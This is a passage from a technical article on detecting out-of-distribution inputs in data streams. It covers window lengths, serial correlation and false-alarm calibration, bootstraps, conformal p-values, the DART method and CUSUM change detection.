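Only the sliding window has to be short. With 1,000 reference scores and 50 sliding ones, the signal from a full window rises from 4.1 to 5.7, and the expected value reaches 1.96 after 18 OOD inputs instead of 24. The extra reference scores come from stored normal data, so they add almost no overhead and do not delay the alarm.

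Average delay alone is a poor way to judge a window, because a short run can end before any alarm. *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) instead considers the probability of detecting the signal at a fixed false-alarm probability, and averages the delay only over detected signals.

### Normal inputs flagged after the run

A window also causes the opposite error, flagging normal inputs after a run of OOD inputs ends. When the fog lifts, the window still contains foggy frames, and the monitor keeps flagging until enough of them have left. With a window of 50 inputs and a threshold of 24 OOD inputs, that takes about 26 normal inputs.

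In a run of 100 OOD inputs, the monitor would on average miss the first 23, flag the other 77, and then flag 26 normal inputs after the run ends. In a run of 30, it would flag only 7 OOD inputs and again 26 normal ones. The alarm would be right to go off, but most of the rejected predictions would be fine. A window of 200 would flag about 150 normal inputs after a long run.

The loss depends on the application. At 30 frames per second, 26 frames are less than a second of driving, while 26 EEG clips of 60 seconds each are 26 minutes of usable predictions.

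The underlying problem is that the test compares sets of inputs and does not classify them individually. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests. To show a person what has changed, they train a second classifier to distinguish normal data from new data, then display the inputs it most confidently labels as new. A stream monitor can use a simpler method, where the window raises the alarm and the per-sample scores determine which inputs in the window to review first.

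### Checking the stream before choosing a window

Past incidents are the best guide to run lengths. Each run should be measured in consecutive OOD inputs rather than seconds, because the window length is also set in inputs. Two minutes of fog are 3,600 frames at 30 frames per second, but only 12 if the monitor samples one frame every ten seconds. The window should suit the shorter incidents that matter, because a window that is somewhat too short still detects a long run, but one that is much too long misses a short run. Incident records probably overstate typical run lengths, since people notice long failures more easily than brief ones.

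It is also necessary to find out what happens to the inputs between their source and the monitor. Three common arrangements break up runs:

- **A load balancer** distributes requests over several copies of the model. With four copies, a monitor attached to one of them sees about a quarter of each run.
- **Batching** groups inputs so that the hardware can process them together. A batch may mix sources, and the log may record the order in which the inputs finished instead of the order in which they arrived.
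- **Many users** share one model, so that consecutive requests come from different people.

Bhaskhar and colleagues briefly allow for the last of these. They expect inputs to a cloud image classifier or a recommendation system to be correlated "when grouped by User ID or location", but their experiments did not include such a stream.

If the lag-1 correlation between scores is near zero in the order the monitor receives them, but clearly positive within each user or camera, the stream is interleaved. When ten users take strict turns, the correlation appears at lag 10.

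### An example with ten users

Suppose ten users take turns sending requests to the spoken-word model, and one starts sending only unfamiliar words. A window of 50 over the merged stream holds five of that user's inputs, so the OOD share is 0.1. The expected signal is then 0.41, and the test rejects about 7% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong. Each window would need about 1,120 scores for the expected signal to reach 1.96, and even then the alarm would not identify the user.

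If the monitor keeps a separate window for each user, the unusual user's window fills with OOD inputs and the signal rises to 4.1. It reaches 1.96 after 24 of that user's requests, or 240 requests in the merged stream. The monitor must store 50 numbers per user.

Ten windows give more chances for a false alarm. At the 5% level, at least one of the nine normal users would be wrongly flagged 37% of the time. Testing each user at the 0.5% level corrects for this but raises the delay to about 35 requests from that user. A user who sends only ten requests never provides enough evidence. Grouping also puts similar normal inputs next to each other, which makes the scores in a window less independent than the formula assumes.

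The grouping has to match the cause of the shift. Fog affects every input from one location, while a faulty microphone affects every input from one device, whoever is using it. If a software update distorted the audio of all ten users at once, the merged window would respond after 24 requests and the separate windows only after about 240. A monitor needs both merged and separate windows if it has to catch failures that affect all users as well as those that affect only one.

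### When to use per-sample scores

A short window is of little use if OOD inputs arrive singly and cannot be grouped into runs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a threshold on single spoken words still catches about a quarter of the OOD words wherever they occur, while the window test flags a window with one OOD word hardly more often than a window with none. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest outlier detection, which judges inputs one at a time, when only 10% of the data are anomalous.

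Detecting a quarter is still a poor result, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the figure falls to about 8% by the bell-curve calculation. Detecting isolated OOD inputs therefore requires a better score. A long window can show that a stream contains a steady 10% of OOD inputs, but it cannot identify which inputs those are.

If OOD inputs may arrive alone or in runs, a single-input detector and a windowed detector can be used together. A strict threshold on single inputs catches the extreme ones at once, and the window catches long runs of moderately high scores. Each detector should use only part of the acceptable false-alarm rate.

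### DART: using shared conditions instead of runs

Even when OOD inputs are not consecutive, a detector can use the conditions they share with normal inputs. Snow, for example, falls on familiar cars and on an unfamiliar vehicle between them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called DART, which assumes that normal and OOD inputs in a batch share the same weather, lighting or sensor noise, and that these conditions persist or change gradually.

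DART keeps two average embeddings, called prototypes, for each of several layers of the network. One represents normal inputs and the other OOD inputs. If an input's embedding lies at distance $d_{\text{N}}$ from the normal prototype and $d_{\text{O}}$ from the OOD prototype, its score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{N}}}{d_{\text{N}} + d_{\text{O}}},$$

averaged over the layers. (The paper uses one minus this value.) No labels are available, so DART has to guess which inputs belong to which prototype:

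1. In the first batch, it divides the inputs by their maximum softmax probability. Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, chooses the cut that makes the two groups as distinct as possible. Their average embeddings become the first prototypes.
2. In each later batch, it scores the inputs with the existing prototypes, divides them again with Otsu's method, and discards those unusually far from their prototype.
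3. It moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new group average.
4. Every tenth batch, it checks the prototypes against a new grouping by softmax probability and swaps them if they appear to be reversed.

Lee, Yang and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with five sets of OOD images. They applied 15 kinds of severe corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to both normal and OOD images. DART's average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the best of 19 other methods. At a 5% false-alarm rate, DART missed 19% of the OOD images and the other method missed 59%. On uncorrupted images, DART's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the next best method.

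The corruption most harmed scores that rely on stored training data. The AUROC of a single-layer Mahalanobis score fell from 0.81 on clean images to 0.26, so corrupted normal images usually scored as less familiar than corrupted OOD ones. DART's advantage was less clear on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. It missed slightly fewer corrupted OOD images than a competitor called OODD (53% against 54%), but OODD had the higher AUROC (0.84 against 0.78).

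Every batch in these main tests contained 100 normal and 100 OOD images, which suits a method that needs examples of both. With a different network and one OOD set, the AUROC was 0.96 for evenly mixed batches and 0.70 when only 10% of the images were OOD. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly raised the AUROC at 10% OOD to 0.96, and gave 0.89 at 1%. But an operator who does not yet know which inputs are OOD has no obvious way to assemble balanced batches. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods that adapt a model during use are similarly sensitive to the share of OOD inputs.

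A stream with no OOD inputs could be even harder. Otsu's method, like 2-means clustering, always produces two groups, so DART would build its OOD prototype from normal images. The lowest proportion of OOD inputs in the published tests is 1%.

DART also needs the OOD inputs to have something in common. It still worked with two OOD sets in the same stream, but its AUROC fell to 0.68 when the stream contained all five. If inputs arrive one at a time, DART first needs a balanced collection of inputs to form its prototypes. With 20 inputs in that collection, its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 across the five OOD sets.

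DART failed most strikingly when the normal images were severely corrupted and the OOD images only mildly. Its AUROC fell below 0.004, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of normal and OOD images the wrong way round. Lee, Yang and colleagues suspect that the classifier was less confident about the damaged normal images than about the clearer OOD ones, which would have given the check for reversed prototypes a wrong reference. They consider such a mismatch unlikely when one camera captures both kinds of input, but it is easier to imagine in a service where each user has a different camera.

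### What weak temporal order costs an adapting model

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* measured how a wrong assumption about the stream affects accuracy in a related task. Its method, OATTA, adjusts a classifier's predictions by learning which class tends to follow which. On streams of small photographs in random order, there was no such pattern to learn, and OATTA lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. It still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when each image had a 30% chance of repeating the previous class, but raised it by 12.2 points when that chance was 98%.

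The optional check compares how well the learned order and the plain class frequencies have predicted recent outputs, and relies on the order only to the extent that it predicts them better. This reduced the loss on random streams to 0.15 points but cut the largest gain to 6.4 points. On real streams, each from a single user or camera, accuracy was slightly better on average without the check. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* therefore recommends omitting the check when the order is known to be informative and using it when there is doubt.

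## Setting the alarm threshold when normal inputs resemble their neighbours

The calculations so far used a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, which gives a 5% false alarm rate if the scores of normal inputs are independent. In real streams they rarely are, and a test that ignores this has a higher false alarm rate than stated, sometimes by a factor of ten.

### How correlation shrinks a sample

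The Mann-Whitney test treats fifty frames of one parked van as fifty independent observations, although together they carry little more information than a single frame.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated window. The usual formula comes from a simple model, the first-order autoregressive series, in which each score's deviation from the mean is $r$ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Scores $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $r^k$. If a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ scores has variance

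$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right) r^k\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Independent scores would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

The table applies this to comparing the mean of 50 correlated scores with the mean of 50 independent reference scores, at a nominal two-sided rate of 5%. It uses a normal approximation, and the exact sum instead of the short formula, which overstates the effect of correlation when $r$ is close to 1.

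| Lag-1 correlation $r$ | Effective size of 50 scores | False alarms per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 34 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 67% |

At $r = 0.5$, for example, the test calculates the variance of the difference between the two means as $1/50 + 1/50 = 0.040$, in units of $\sigma^2$. The true value is $1/50 + 1/17$, or about 0.078. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.4 times the one the test uses, so the threshold of 1.96 is only 1.4 true standard deviations from zero.

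The last row is plausible for video. If the resemblance between scores fades over about three seconds, a camera recording 30 frames per second produces scores with $r$ near 0.99.

A longer reference window strengthens the signal but makes this problem worse. With 1,000 reference scores, the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 24% at $r = 0.5$ and from 49% to 61% at $r = 0.9$. A reference window this long adds almost no noise, so nearly all the error comes from the sliding window, whose noise is underestimated.

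### Measured false-alarm rates

Dedecker and Saulière (2016), in *The Mann-Whitney U-statistic for α-dependent sequences*, worked out what correlation does to the Mann-Whitney test itself. They proved that $U$ still follows a bell curve in long samples, provided that the dependence between scores fades fast enough, but with a different variance. For $n$ correlated scores $S_t$ and $m$ independent reference scores, it is

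$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{U}{nm}\right) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}\big(G(S_0)\big) + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\text{Cov}\big(G(S_0), G(S_k)\big)\right] + \frac{1}{12\,m},$$

where $G(s)$ is the chance that a reference score lies below $s$, and the last term assumes no shift. The standard formula leaves out the covariances.

The simulation compared a series with $r = 0.5$ to an independent sample with the same mean. At a nominal 5% level, the test without the covariances rejected the null hypothesis in 18% to 19% of trials, close to the rate given by the normal approximation. The rate was the same with 150 correlated scores as with 750. Adding the covariances for the first four lags lowered it to between 5% and 7%.

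The user has to choose how many lags to include. Dedecker and Saulière advise reading the number off a plot of the estimated covariances. No such correction works if the dependence fades too slowly, because $U$ may then not follow a bell curve.

Hydrologists know the problem from rainfall and river records. Yue and Wang (2004) studied whether the effective sample size can correct the Mann-Kendall test, a rank test for gradual trends. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *The importance of prewhitening in change point analysis under persistence*, examined the Pettitt test. This test computes the Mann-Whitney statistic for every way of splitting a series into an earlier and a later part, and keeps the largest value. In simulated series of 20 to 250 values with no change, its false detections rose quickly with the lag-1 correlation, and faster than those of the Mann-Kendall test.

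Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, measured the effect on drift detectors, using records of an electricity market and of airline delays. These detectors track a classifier's errors, so they need labels, but the statistical problem is the same. They set the thresholds on shuffled data so that 5% of runs would contain a false alarm. When the data was in its original order, 68% to 99% of runs contained one.

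Correlation caused only some of the false alarms. When Prati and de Faria divided the test statistic by an estimate of the extra spread from correlation, the share of runs with a false alarm fell from 99% to between 22% and 25% on the electricity data, and from about 75% to about 48% on the airline data. They attribute the remaining false alarms to real, gradual changes in the data. The correction also reduced the chance of detecting deliberately corrupted inputs, from over 90% to between 9% and 29% on the electricity data.

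Many benchmarks would not reveal how correlation between normal inputs affects the alarm threshold. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of synthetic streams for correlation at 20 lags and found none, so tuning a detector on those streams never exposes it to correlated normal data.

### Testing at every step

A monitor that tests after every frame runs 108,000 tests an hour at 30 frames per second. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 scores, so false alarms come in clusters. Even if the windows did not overlap, a 5% false alarm rate per test would produce 108 false alarms an hour.

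An operator cares about the false-alarm rate per hour or per recording, so the rate per test has to be much lower. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. Allowing a 5% chance of any false alarm in an hour gives each test a rate of about 1 in 2 million, which requires a threshold of 5.0 standard deviations. Even in a window full of OOD inputs, a score as good as the one for spoken words gives an expected signal of only 4.1, so the monitor would miss most of these windows.

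The Bonferroni correction is too strict for overlapping windows because it counts near-duplicates as separate chances of error. It also requires accurate individual p-values, which correlation distorts most in the tails. At $r = 0.5$, a threshold of 5.0 is only about 3.6 true standard deviations from zero. About 34 normal windows an hour would exceed it, although the correction is meant to allow an average of 0.05.

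The right threshold also depends on how long the monitor runs. On a simulated stream with no change, the default threshold that Prati and de Faria tested gave a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs, depending on the detector's memory. In one configuration, limiting false alarms to 5% of runs required a threshold of 12.0 for streams of 1,000 inputs and 20.8 for streams of 3,000.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data, with one test a day. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 normal days when each batch held 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when each held 200. Its customary threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for sample size. Correlation between neighbouring inputs could also cause false alarms, since 200 scores with $r = 0.6$ estimate a mean only about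 as precisely as 50 independent scores.

Singh also concludes that Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but lowers sensitivity. But the appendix lists the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction for every test and batch size, so the experiment does not support the claimed reduction. The daily batches were independent random draws, so even this study left out serial correlation.

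### A steady scene against a varied reference

A car waiting at a red light can trigger the test even though every frame is ordinary. The random reference window that Bhaskhar and colleagues use would, for a car, mix motorways, side streets, sun and rain. The sliding window at the light holds 50 frames of one scene, all with nearly the same score. If that score exceeds 40 of the 50 reference scores, as it would for about a fifth of normal frames, then $U = 50 \times 40 = 2{,}000$, which is above the test's rejection threshold of 1,534.

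A perfectly steady scene passes only if its score is higher than 20 to 30 of the 50 reference scores, which covers 11 of the 51 possible ranks. If a normal scene is equally likely to have any rank, 78% of steady scenes will trigger the two-sided test. Because the scores within a steady scene are perfectly correlated, a longer window does not help until the light changes.

Comparing frames at a red light with frames from other red lights removes any systematic difference between waiting and driving. It hardly changes the 78%, though, because frames from a single stop still vary much less than frames drawn from many stops. The monitor also has to compare whole stops. It could compute the average score for the current stop and compare it with the averages for 50 earlier stops. If the current stop is as normal as the others, it has a 1 in 51 chance of having the highest average.

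Matching needs enough normal data for every context and a reliable way to recognise the context. Wheel speed is a good signal for this because fog does not alter it. If the monitor instead looked for reference images similar to the current one, it might match a foggy image to normal scenes that are grey and low in contrast, and so miss the fog. If it took its reference from the first seconds of the same stop, it could detect fog that rolls in later, but not fog that was there from the start.

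Setting the threshold also requires deciding which variation counts as normal. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) argues that definitions of drift written for independent data need major changes when the data are dependent. It rejects stationarity, the usual notion of an unchanging time series, as a substitute. For example, a camera's scores may rise every evening, and whether that counts as a shift depends on whether the training data included evenings.

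### Calibrating on whole normal recordings

Kifer and colleagues calibrated their threshold on simulated streams of independent points, but real recordings can take the place of the simulation:

1. Collect normal recordings that cover the intended conditions, and keep them out of the training data, the coreset and the reference window.
2. Run the complete monitor on each recording in its original order.
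3. Note the largest value of the statistic in each recording.
4. Choose the threshold that only an acceptable share of the recordings exceeds.

This procedure accounts for correlation, repeated testing and steady scenes together, without modelling any of them. The recordings should be about as long as the period the operator wants a guarantee to cover.

Calibration must also use the same window lengths as the monitor in use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares the average of 500 validation samples with the average of 100 recent ones. Calibrating it by splitting the validation samples into two halves of 250 underestimates the noise in the 100-sample average. Normal behaviour then exceeded the threshold about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

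Calibrating the threshold requires many separate recordings. An hour of video contains over 100,000 windows, but they may all come from one car in one town. Setting a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate per recording requires at least about 20 recordings. An unnoticed OOD stretch in one of them can push the threshold too high.

A threshold that tolerates all normal variation may miss real shifts. When Prati and de Faria calibrated on normal streams in their original order, the false alarms disappeared, but the detector lost nearly all its ability to detect the corruption. *What Changed?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for well-known change detectors, which were calibrated on drift-free streams to eliminate false alarms. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting tried, and Page-Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every drift in a standard synthetic benchmark.

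Another weakness of the Mann-Whitney statistic here is that it has a maximum. About one steady normal scene in 51 scores higher than all 50 reference scores and produces the maximum, $U = 2{,}500$. If the threshold is set high enough to avoid an alarm on that scene, no input can trigger one. With 1,000 reference scores, only one steady normal scene in 1,001 reaches the maximum. A comparison of means has no maximum.

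### Thinning the stream and removing the predictable part

The simplest way to reduce correlation is to keep only every $k$-th score. With $r = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.35 between scores ten steps apart and 0.10 between scores 22 steps apart. A test on every 22nd score would have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, instead of 49%.

Thinning discards less information than the number of dropped scores suggests. Keeping every tenth score reduces the effective sample size of a long stretch by only 8%, because the nine scores in between were mostly redundant. Keeping every 22nd reduces it by 29%. The larger drawback is delay if the window still has to hold 50 scores. The spoken-word detector needed 24 OOD inputs before its expected signal reached the threshold, and keeping one score in 22 would raise that to 528 inputs. Thinning also doesn't correct for variation that lasts for minutes, such as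 a change in daylight.

Prewhitening keeps every input but removes the part of each score that the previous one predicts. The monitor estimates $r$ from a long normal recording, replaces each score with the residual

$$e_t = s_t - r\,s_{t-1},$$

and tests the residuals. The reference also has to consist of residuals, so it must come from continuous recordings. Isolated, randomly chosen training inputs have no previous score to subtract.

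A shift that raises every score by $\Delta$ raises the residuals by only $(1-r)\Delta$ after the first OOD input. Their noise shrinks too, to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the original, but not as much. The strength of the signal per input changes by the factor

$$\frac{1-r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}},$$

which is exactly the loss that the effective sample size predicts. Prewhitening corrects the false-alarm rate but does not recover information that the correlated scores never contained. At $r = 0.9$, a rise of one standard deviation becomes 0.23. A sudden shift does produce one large residual, of 2.3 standard deviations, when it begins. Fog that thickens slowly does not.

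Short series make the estimate of $r$ too low, and a real change in the data makes it too high. The best method that Serinaldi and Kilsby found for autoregressive series estimated $r$ and the size of the change together, then corrected for the bias. This reduced false detections to between roughly 4% and 14%, with the worst results at high correlations. In their simulations of the Mann-Kendall test, a popular variant was completely ineffective because it added the estimated trend back without rescaling the residuals.

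The autoregressive model can also be wrong. In series whose correlations fade very slowly, the Pettitt test's false detection rate reached about 22% in some settings, even when Serinaldi and Kilsby used the correct model to remove the correlations. They still recommend the autoregressive correction as a practical choice for short series, alongside a correction for long memory, so that the user can compare the results.

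Very short windows contain too little data to estimate $r$. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, a 2019 study of single-patient medical trials, found that corrected tests for a change in slope rejected the null hypothesis too often with 12 or fewer observations, even when the data had no serial correlation.

Correcting the variance is an alternative to prewhitening when correlation is mild. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compared the two for a moving-sum detector. Without adjustment, the detector always raised an alarm on correlated data. With the corrected variance, it worked well when correlation was weak, but the paper recommends using autoregressive residuals when it is strong.

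### Block and wild bootstraps

A permutation test needs no formula for the variance. It pools the scores of both windows, shuffles them many times, and records how large the difference between the windows becomes by chance. But shuffling destroys the serial correlation, so these differences are too small. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) warn in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* that permutation causes too many false positives on time series.

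A block bootstrap creates artificial streams by joining randomly chosen blocks of consecutive scores from normal recordings, keeping the order within each block. To set a threshold, the operator runs the monitor on many of these streams and records the largest statistic from each. The joins break the correlation, so blocks should be much longer than both the window and the time over which scores stay correlated, but longer blocks leave fewer distinct ones to draw from.

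There is no automatic way to know whether the blocks are long enough. Prati and de Faria used blocks of 100 steps, about twice their detector's memory, to put a confidence interval on a correlation. The intervals widened with blocks of 1,000 steps, which suggests that 100 steps was too short to capture some of the slow variation.

The wild bootstrap leaves the scores in place and multiplies their deviations from the mean by random weights that change slowly. Chwialkowski and colleagues give a simple recipe for the weights:

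$$W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is an independent draw from a standard bell curve and $\ell$ sets how many steps the weights remember. For an average of $n$ scores, one bootstrap value is

$$M^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_t\,(s_t - \bar{s}).$$

Neighbouring scores get similar weights, so their correlation still contributes to the spread of $M^*$. Distant scores get unrelated weights, so their products cancel on average. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the bootstrap values from perhaps 1,000 repetitions. A version in *A Max-Correlation White Noise Test for Weakly Dependent Time Series* (2016) uses one random weight for each block of observations.

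The memory $\ell$ plays the same role as block length. In a long autoregressive series with $r = 0.9$, setting $\ell = 10$ captures only about half of the true variance of the average, while $\ell = 50$ captures 84%. If $\ell$ is too large, there are few independent weights, so the threshold becomes unreliable.

Chwialkowski and colleagues apply the method to a test that compares entire distributions and can work directly on embeddings. They prove that the test's false-alarm rate approaches the stated rate as the series grow, provided that the process does not change over time and its dependence fades quickly. Even when both conditions hold, this result gives little assurance for a window of 50 scores that carries only as much information as three independent scores, so a bootstrap for such a monitor needs long recordings of normal inputs.

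*Tests for Independence of High-Dimensional Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) notes that the original method was designed mainly for averages and similar sums, and uses a modified version for more complex statistics. The operator can set the threshold in advance, so the computation need not slow down a live monitor.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a score into a probability by ranking it among held-out normal scores. With $n$ calibration scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a new score $s$, it is

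$$p = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge s\} + 1}{n + 1}.$$

If the new score is higher than all 99 calibration scores, for example, $p = 1/100$.

The guarantee requires the new score and the calibration scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the chance that $p$ is at most 5% is no more than 5%. This holds even for a poor score and does not require the scores to be normally distributed. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive frames of a drive are not, because shuffling them would mix frames from dusk with frames from noon.

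*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) proves that the Mann-Whitney statistic, which the window test uses, is equivalent to an average of conformal p-values. In the earlier example, with reference scores 1, 2 and 4 and sliding scores 3, 5 and 6, the p-values are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their sum is 1, which gives $U = 3 + 9 - 4 \times 1 = 8$. Serial correlation therefore affects both methods in the same way. Each p-value may be valid by itself, but the average over a window varies more than it would with independent scores.

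Calibrating on a single recording can make even the individual p-values wrong. Suppose 1,000 calibration frames come from one drive with a clean windscreen. On a later drive, a little dirt raises every score slightly above the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. Every frame then has a p-value below 5%, although the model may handle the dirt well.

### One window per recording

Kaur and colleagues' method, CODiT, scores whole windows. It addresses this problem by drawing one random window from each calibration recording. If the recordings are independent and come from the same distribution, the windows are too, so the guarantee holds for a window from a new recording.

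This leaves a very small calibration set. The driving experiment had 13 calibration recordings, so the smallest possible p-value was $1/14$, or 7.1%. A single p-value could therefore never reach the usual 5% level, however strange the input. Reaching 5% takes 19 recordings, 1% takes 99, and 0.1% takes 999.

Kaur and colleagues get a p-value below $1/14$ by drawing 20 calibration sets and combining the resulting p-values with Fisher's method. That method requires independent p-values, and these probably aren't independent, since all 20 concern the same input window and draw on the same 13 recordings. The combined p-value may therefore be smaller than the evidence justifies.

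They also tried the opposite approach on recordings of cars, calibrating on every overlapping window from 34 recordings. This gave about 862 windows, which were clearly not independent. Averaged over five random splits of the recordings, the false-alarm rate still matched the stated rate at levels from 5% to 50%. This is encouraging, but the average doesn't show how false alarms are distributed across drives. A 5% rate could mean a few false alarms on every drive or constant false alarms on one drive in twenty.

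Reusing one calibration set creates a similar problem over time. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of inputs would need a new calibration set for each input, which is too slow for live use. If a monitor has 19 calibration recordings and raises an alarm whenever a new input scores higher than all of them, its 5% false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The set has a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) of containing no score from the highest 10% of normal scores. If that happens, the monitor's actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% for as long as it uses that set.

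*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), a later version of the work on CODiT, combines the p-values from all sliding windows in a recording. Its merging rules, such as Bonferroni and the arithmetic mean, can bound false alarms even when windows overlap. For example, twice the average of several p-values is a valid p-value however strongly they depend on one another. But merging cannot make up for a shortage of recordings. If no window's p-value can fall below $1/14$, neither twice their average nor the Bonferroni value for two or more windows can fall below $1/7$.

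The effective sample size for setting the threshold is therefore the number of exchangeable units, and what counts as a unit depends on the application. For EEGs the unit is probably the patient, so 1,000 clips from 13 patients provide 13 units. Conformal martingales, which accumulate p-values over a stream, also depend on exchangeable data.

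## Accumulating evidence with a change detector

A window test fixes in advance how many scores it pools, but no single number suits every shift. A covered lens can push scores so high that ten frames are enough for an alarm. A thin haze may take hundreds of frames to detect, and a window of 50 can't hold that many. A change detector keeps a running total, which unusual scores raise and ordinary scores lower, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A strong shift triggers the alarm within a few inputs, and a weak one triggers it later if the shift lasts long enough.

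### The CUSUM rule

The best-known change detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

1. Estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores from normal recordings, and convert each new score to $z_t = (s_t - \mu)/\sigma$.
2. Start the total at $C_0 = 0$.
3. For each new score, subtract a constant $k$, the allowance, and add the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero:

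$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

4. Raise an alarm when $C_t$ reaches the threshold $h$.

With $k = 0.5$, the scores 0.2, 1.5, 2.0, −0.1 and 1.8 give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.5, 1.9 and 3.2. Normal scores average zero, so the total tends to fall by $k$ per input and stays near zero. If a shift raises the average score by $\delta$, the total climbs by $\delta - k$ per input on average.

The reset removes the need for a fixed window. $C_t$ is the largest sum of $z_i - k$ over all stretches of inputs that end at the newest one, or zero if every such sum is negative. CUSUM therefore checks windows of every length while storing a single number.

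The usual allowance is half the smallest shift worth detecting, which follows from the general form of the rule. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, which adds up $\log\big(g(s_t)/f(s_t)\big)$, where $f$ is the density of normal scores and $g$ the density of OOD scores. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres $\delta$ apart, this logarithm equals $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$, which is the simple rule with $k = \delta/2$, scaled by $\delta$.

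An allowance of 0.5 is thus ideal for a shift of one standard deviation, but it works for other shifts too. A standard approximation for independent scores gives these delays at a threshold of 10:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average inputs until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 125 |
| 0.25 | 2,075 |

For the largest shift, the Mann-Whitney test with a window of 50 needs about 12 inputs before its expected signal reaches 1.96, because it uses only ranks. A shift of 0.25 is smaller than the change detector's allowance, so the total still tends to fall and reaches the threshold only by chance.

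### Measuring delay and false alarms

Detection delay is the time between the start of a shift and the first alarm. It depends on the total when the shift begins, so Guo and colleagues use the average delay for the worst-case starting time and earlier scores. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero.

The mean time to false alarm is the average time until the first alarm on a stream with no shift. Operators may find it easier to think in false alarms per hour. *STREAM-OOD* (Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, 2026), a study of traffic cameras, also measures fragmentation, the average number of separate alerts per real event, which is ideally one. A monitor whose alarm switches on and off throughout a snowstorm has high fragmentation, because it sends the operator many alerts for a single event.

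The threshold trades these quantities against each other. For independent scores, an allowance of 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the same approximation gives:

| | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs between false alarms | 938 | 141,000 |
| Time between false alarms, at 25 frames per second | 38 seconds | 94 minutes |
| False alarms per hour | 96 | 0.6 |
| Delay in inputs | 10 | 20 |
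| Delay in time | 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but makes false alarms 150 times rarer. Guo and colleagues cite a theorem that describes this pattern. A threshold of $b$ guarantees an average of at least $e^b$ inputs between false alarms, while the delay grows only in proportion to $b$. At $b = 10$ the guaranteed average is 22,000 inputs, which is lower than the actual average here. Even with an average of 94 minutes between false alarms, the chance of one within an hour is about 47%.

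Serial correlation makes these figures far too optimistic. With a lag-1 correlation of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, a rough random-walk calculation gives a few hundred inputs between false alarms, which is 10 to 20 seconds instead of 94 minutes. Raising the threshold to about 27 would restore the 94 minutes, but it would also increase the detection delay from 20 inputs to about 55, close to the threefold loss expected from the effective sample size.

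If a normal scene is perfectly steady and scores above the allowance, the total eventually passes any threshold. About 31% of steady normal scenes score that high. For example, if a parked van keeps the score at one standard deviation above average, the total reaches 10 after 20 frames, just as it would in a real shift. CUSUM therefore also needs a threshold calibrated on whole normal recordings.

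### CUSUM on prediction errors

Guo and colleagues applied CUSUM to models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. They monitored the distance between the predicted and actual paths instead of a score from embeddings. To create OOD cases, they slightly altered one frame of a vehicle's recorded path in a way that was physically plausible but chosen to mislead the model.

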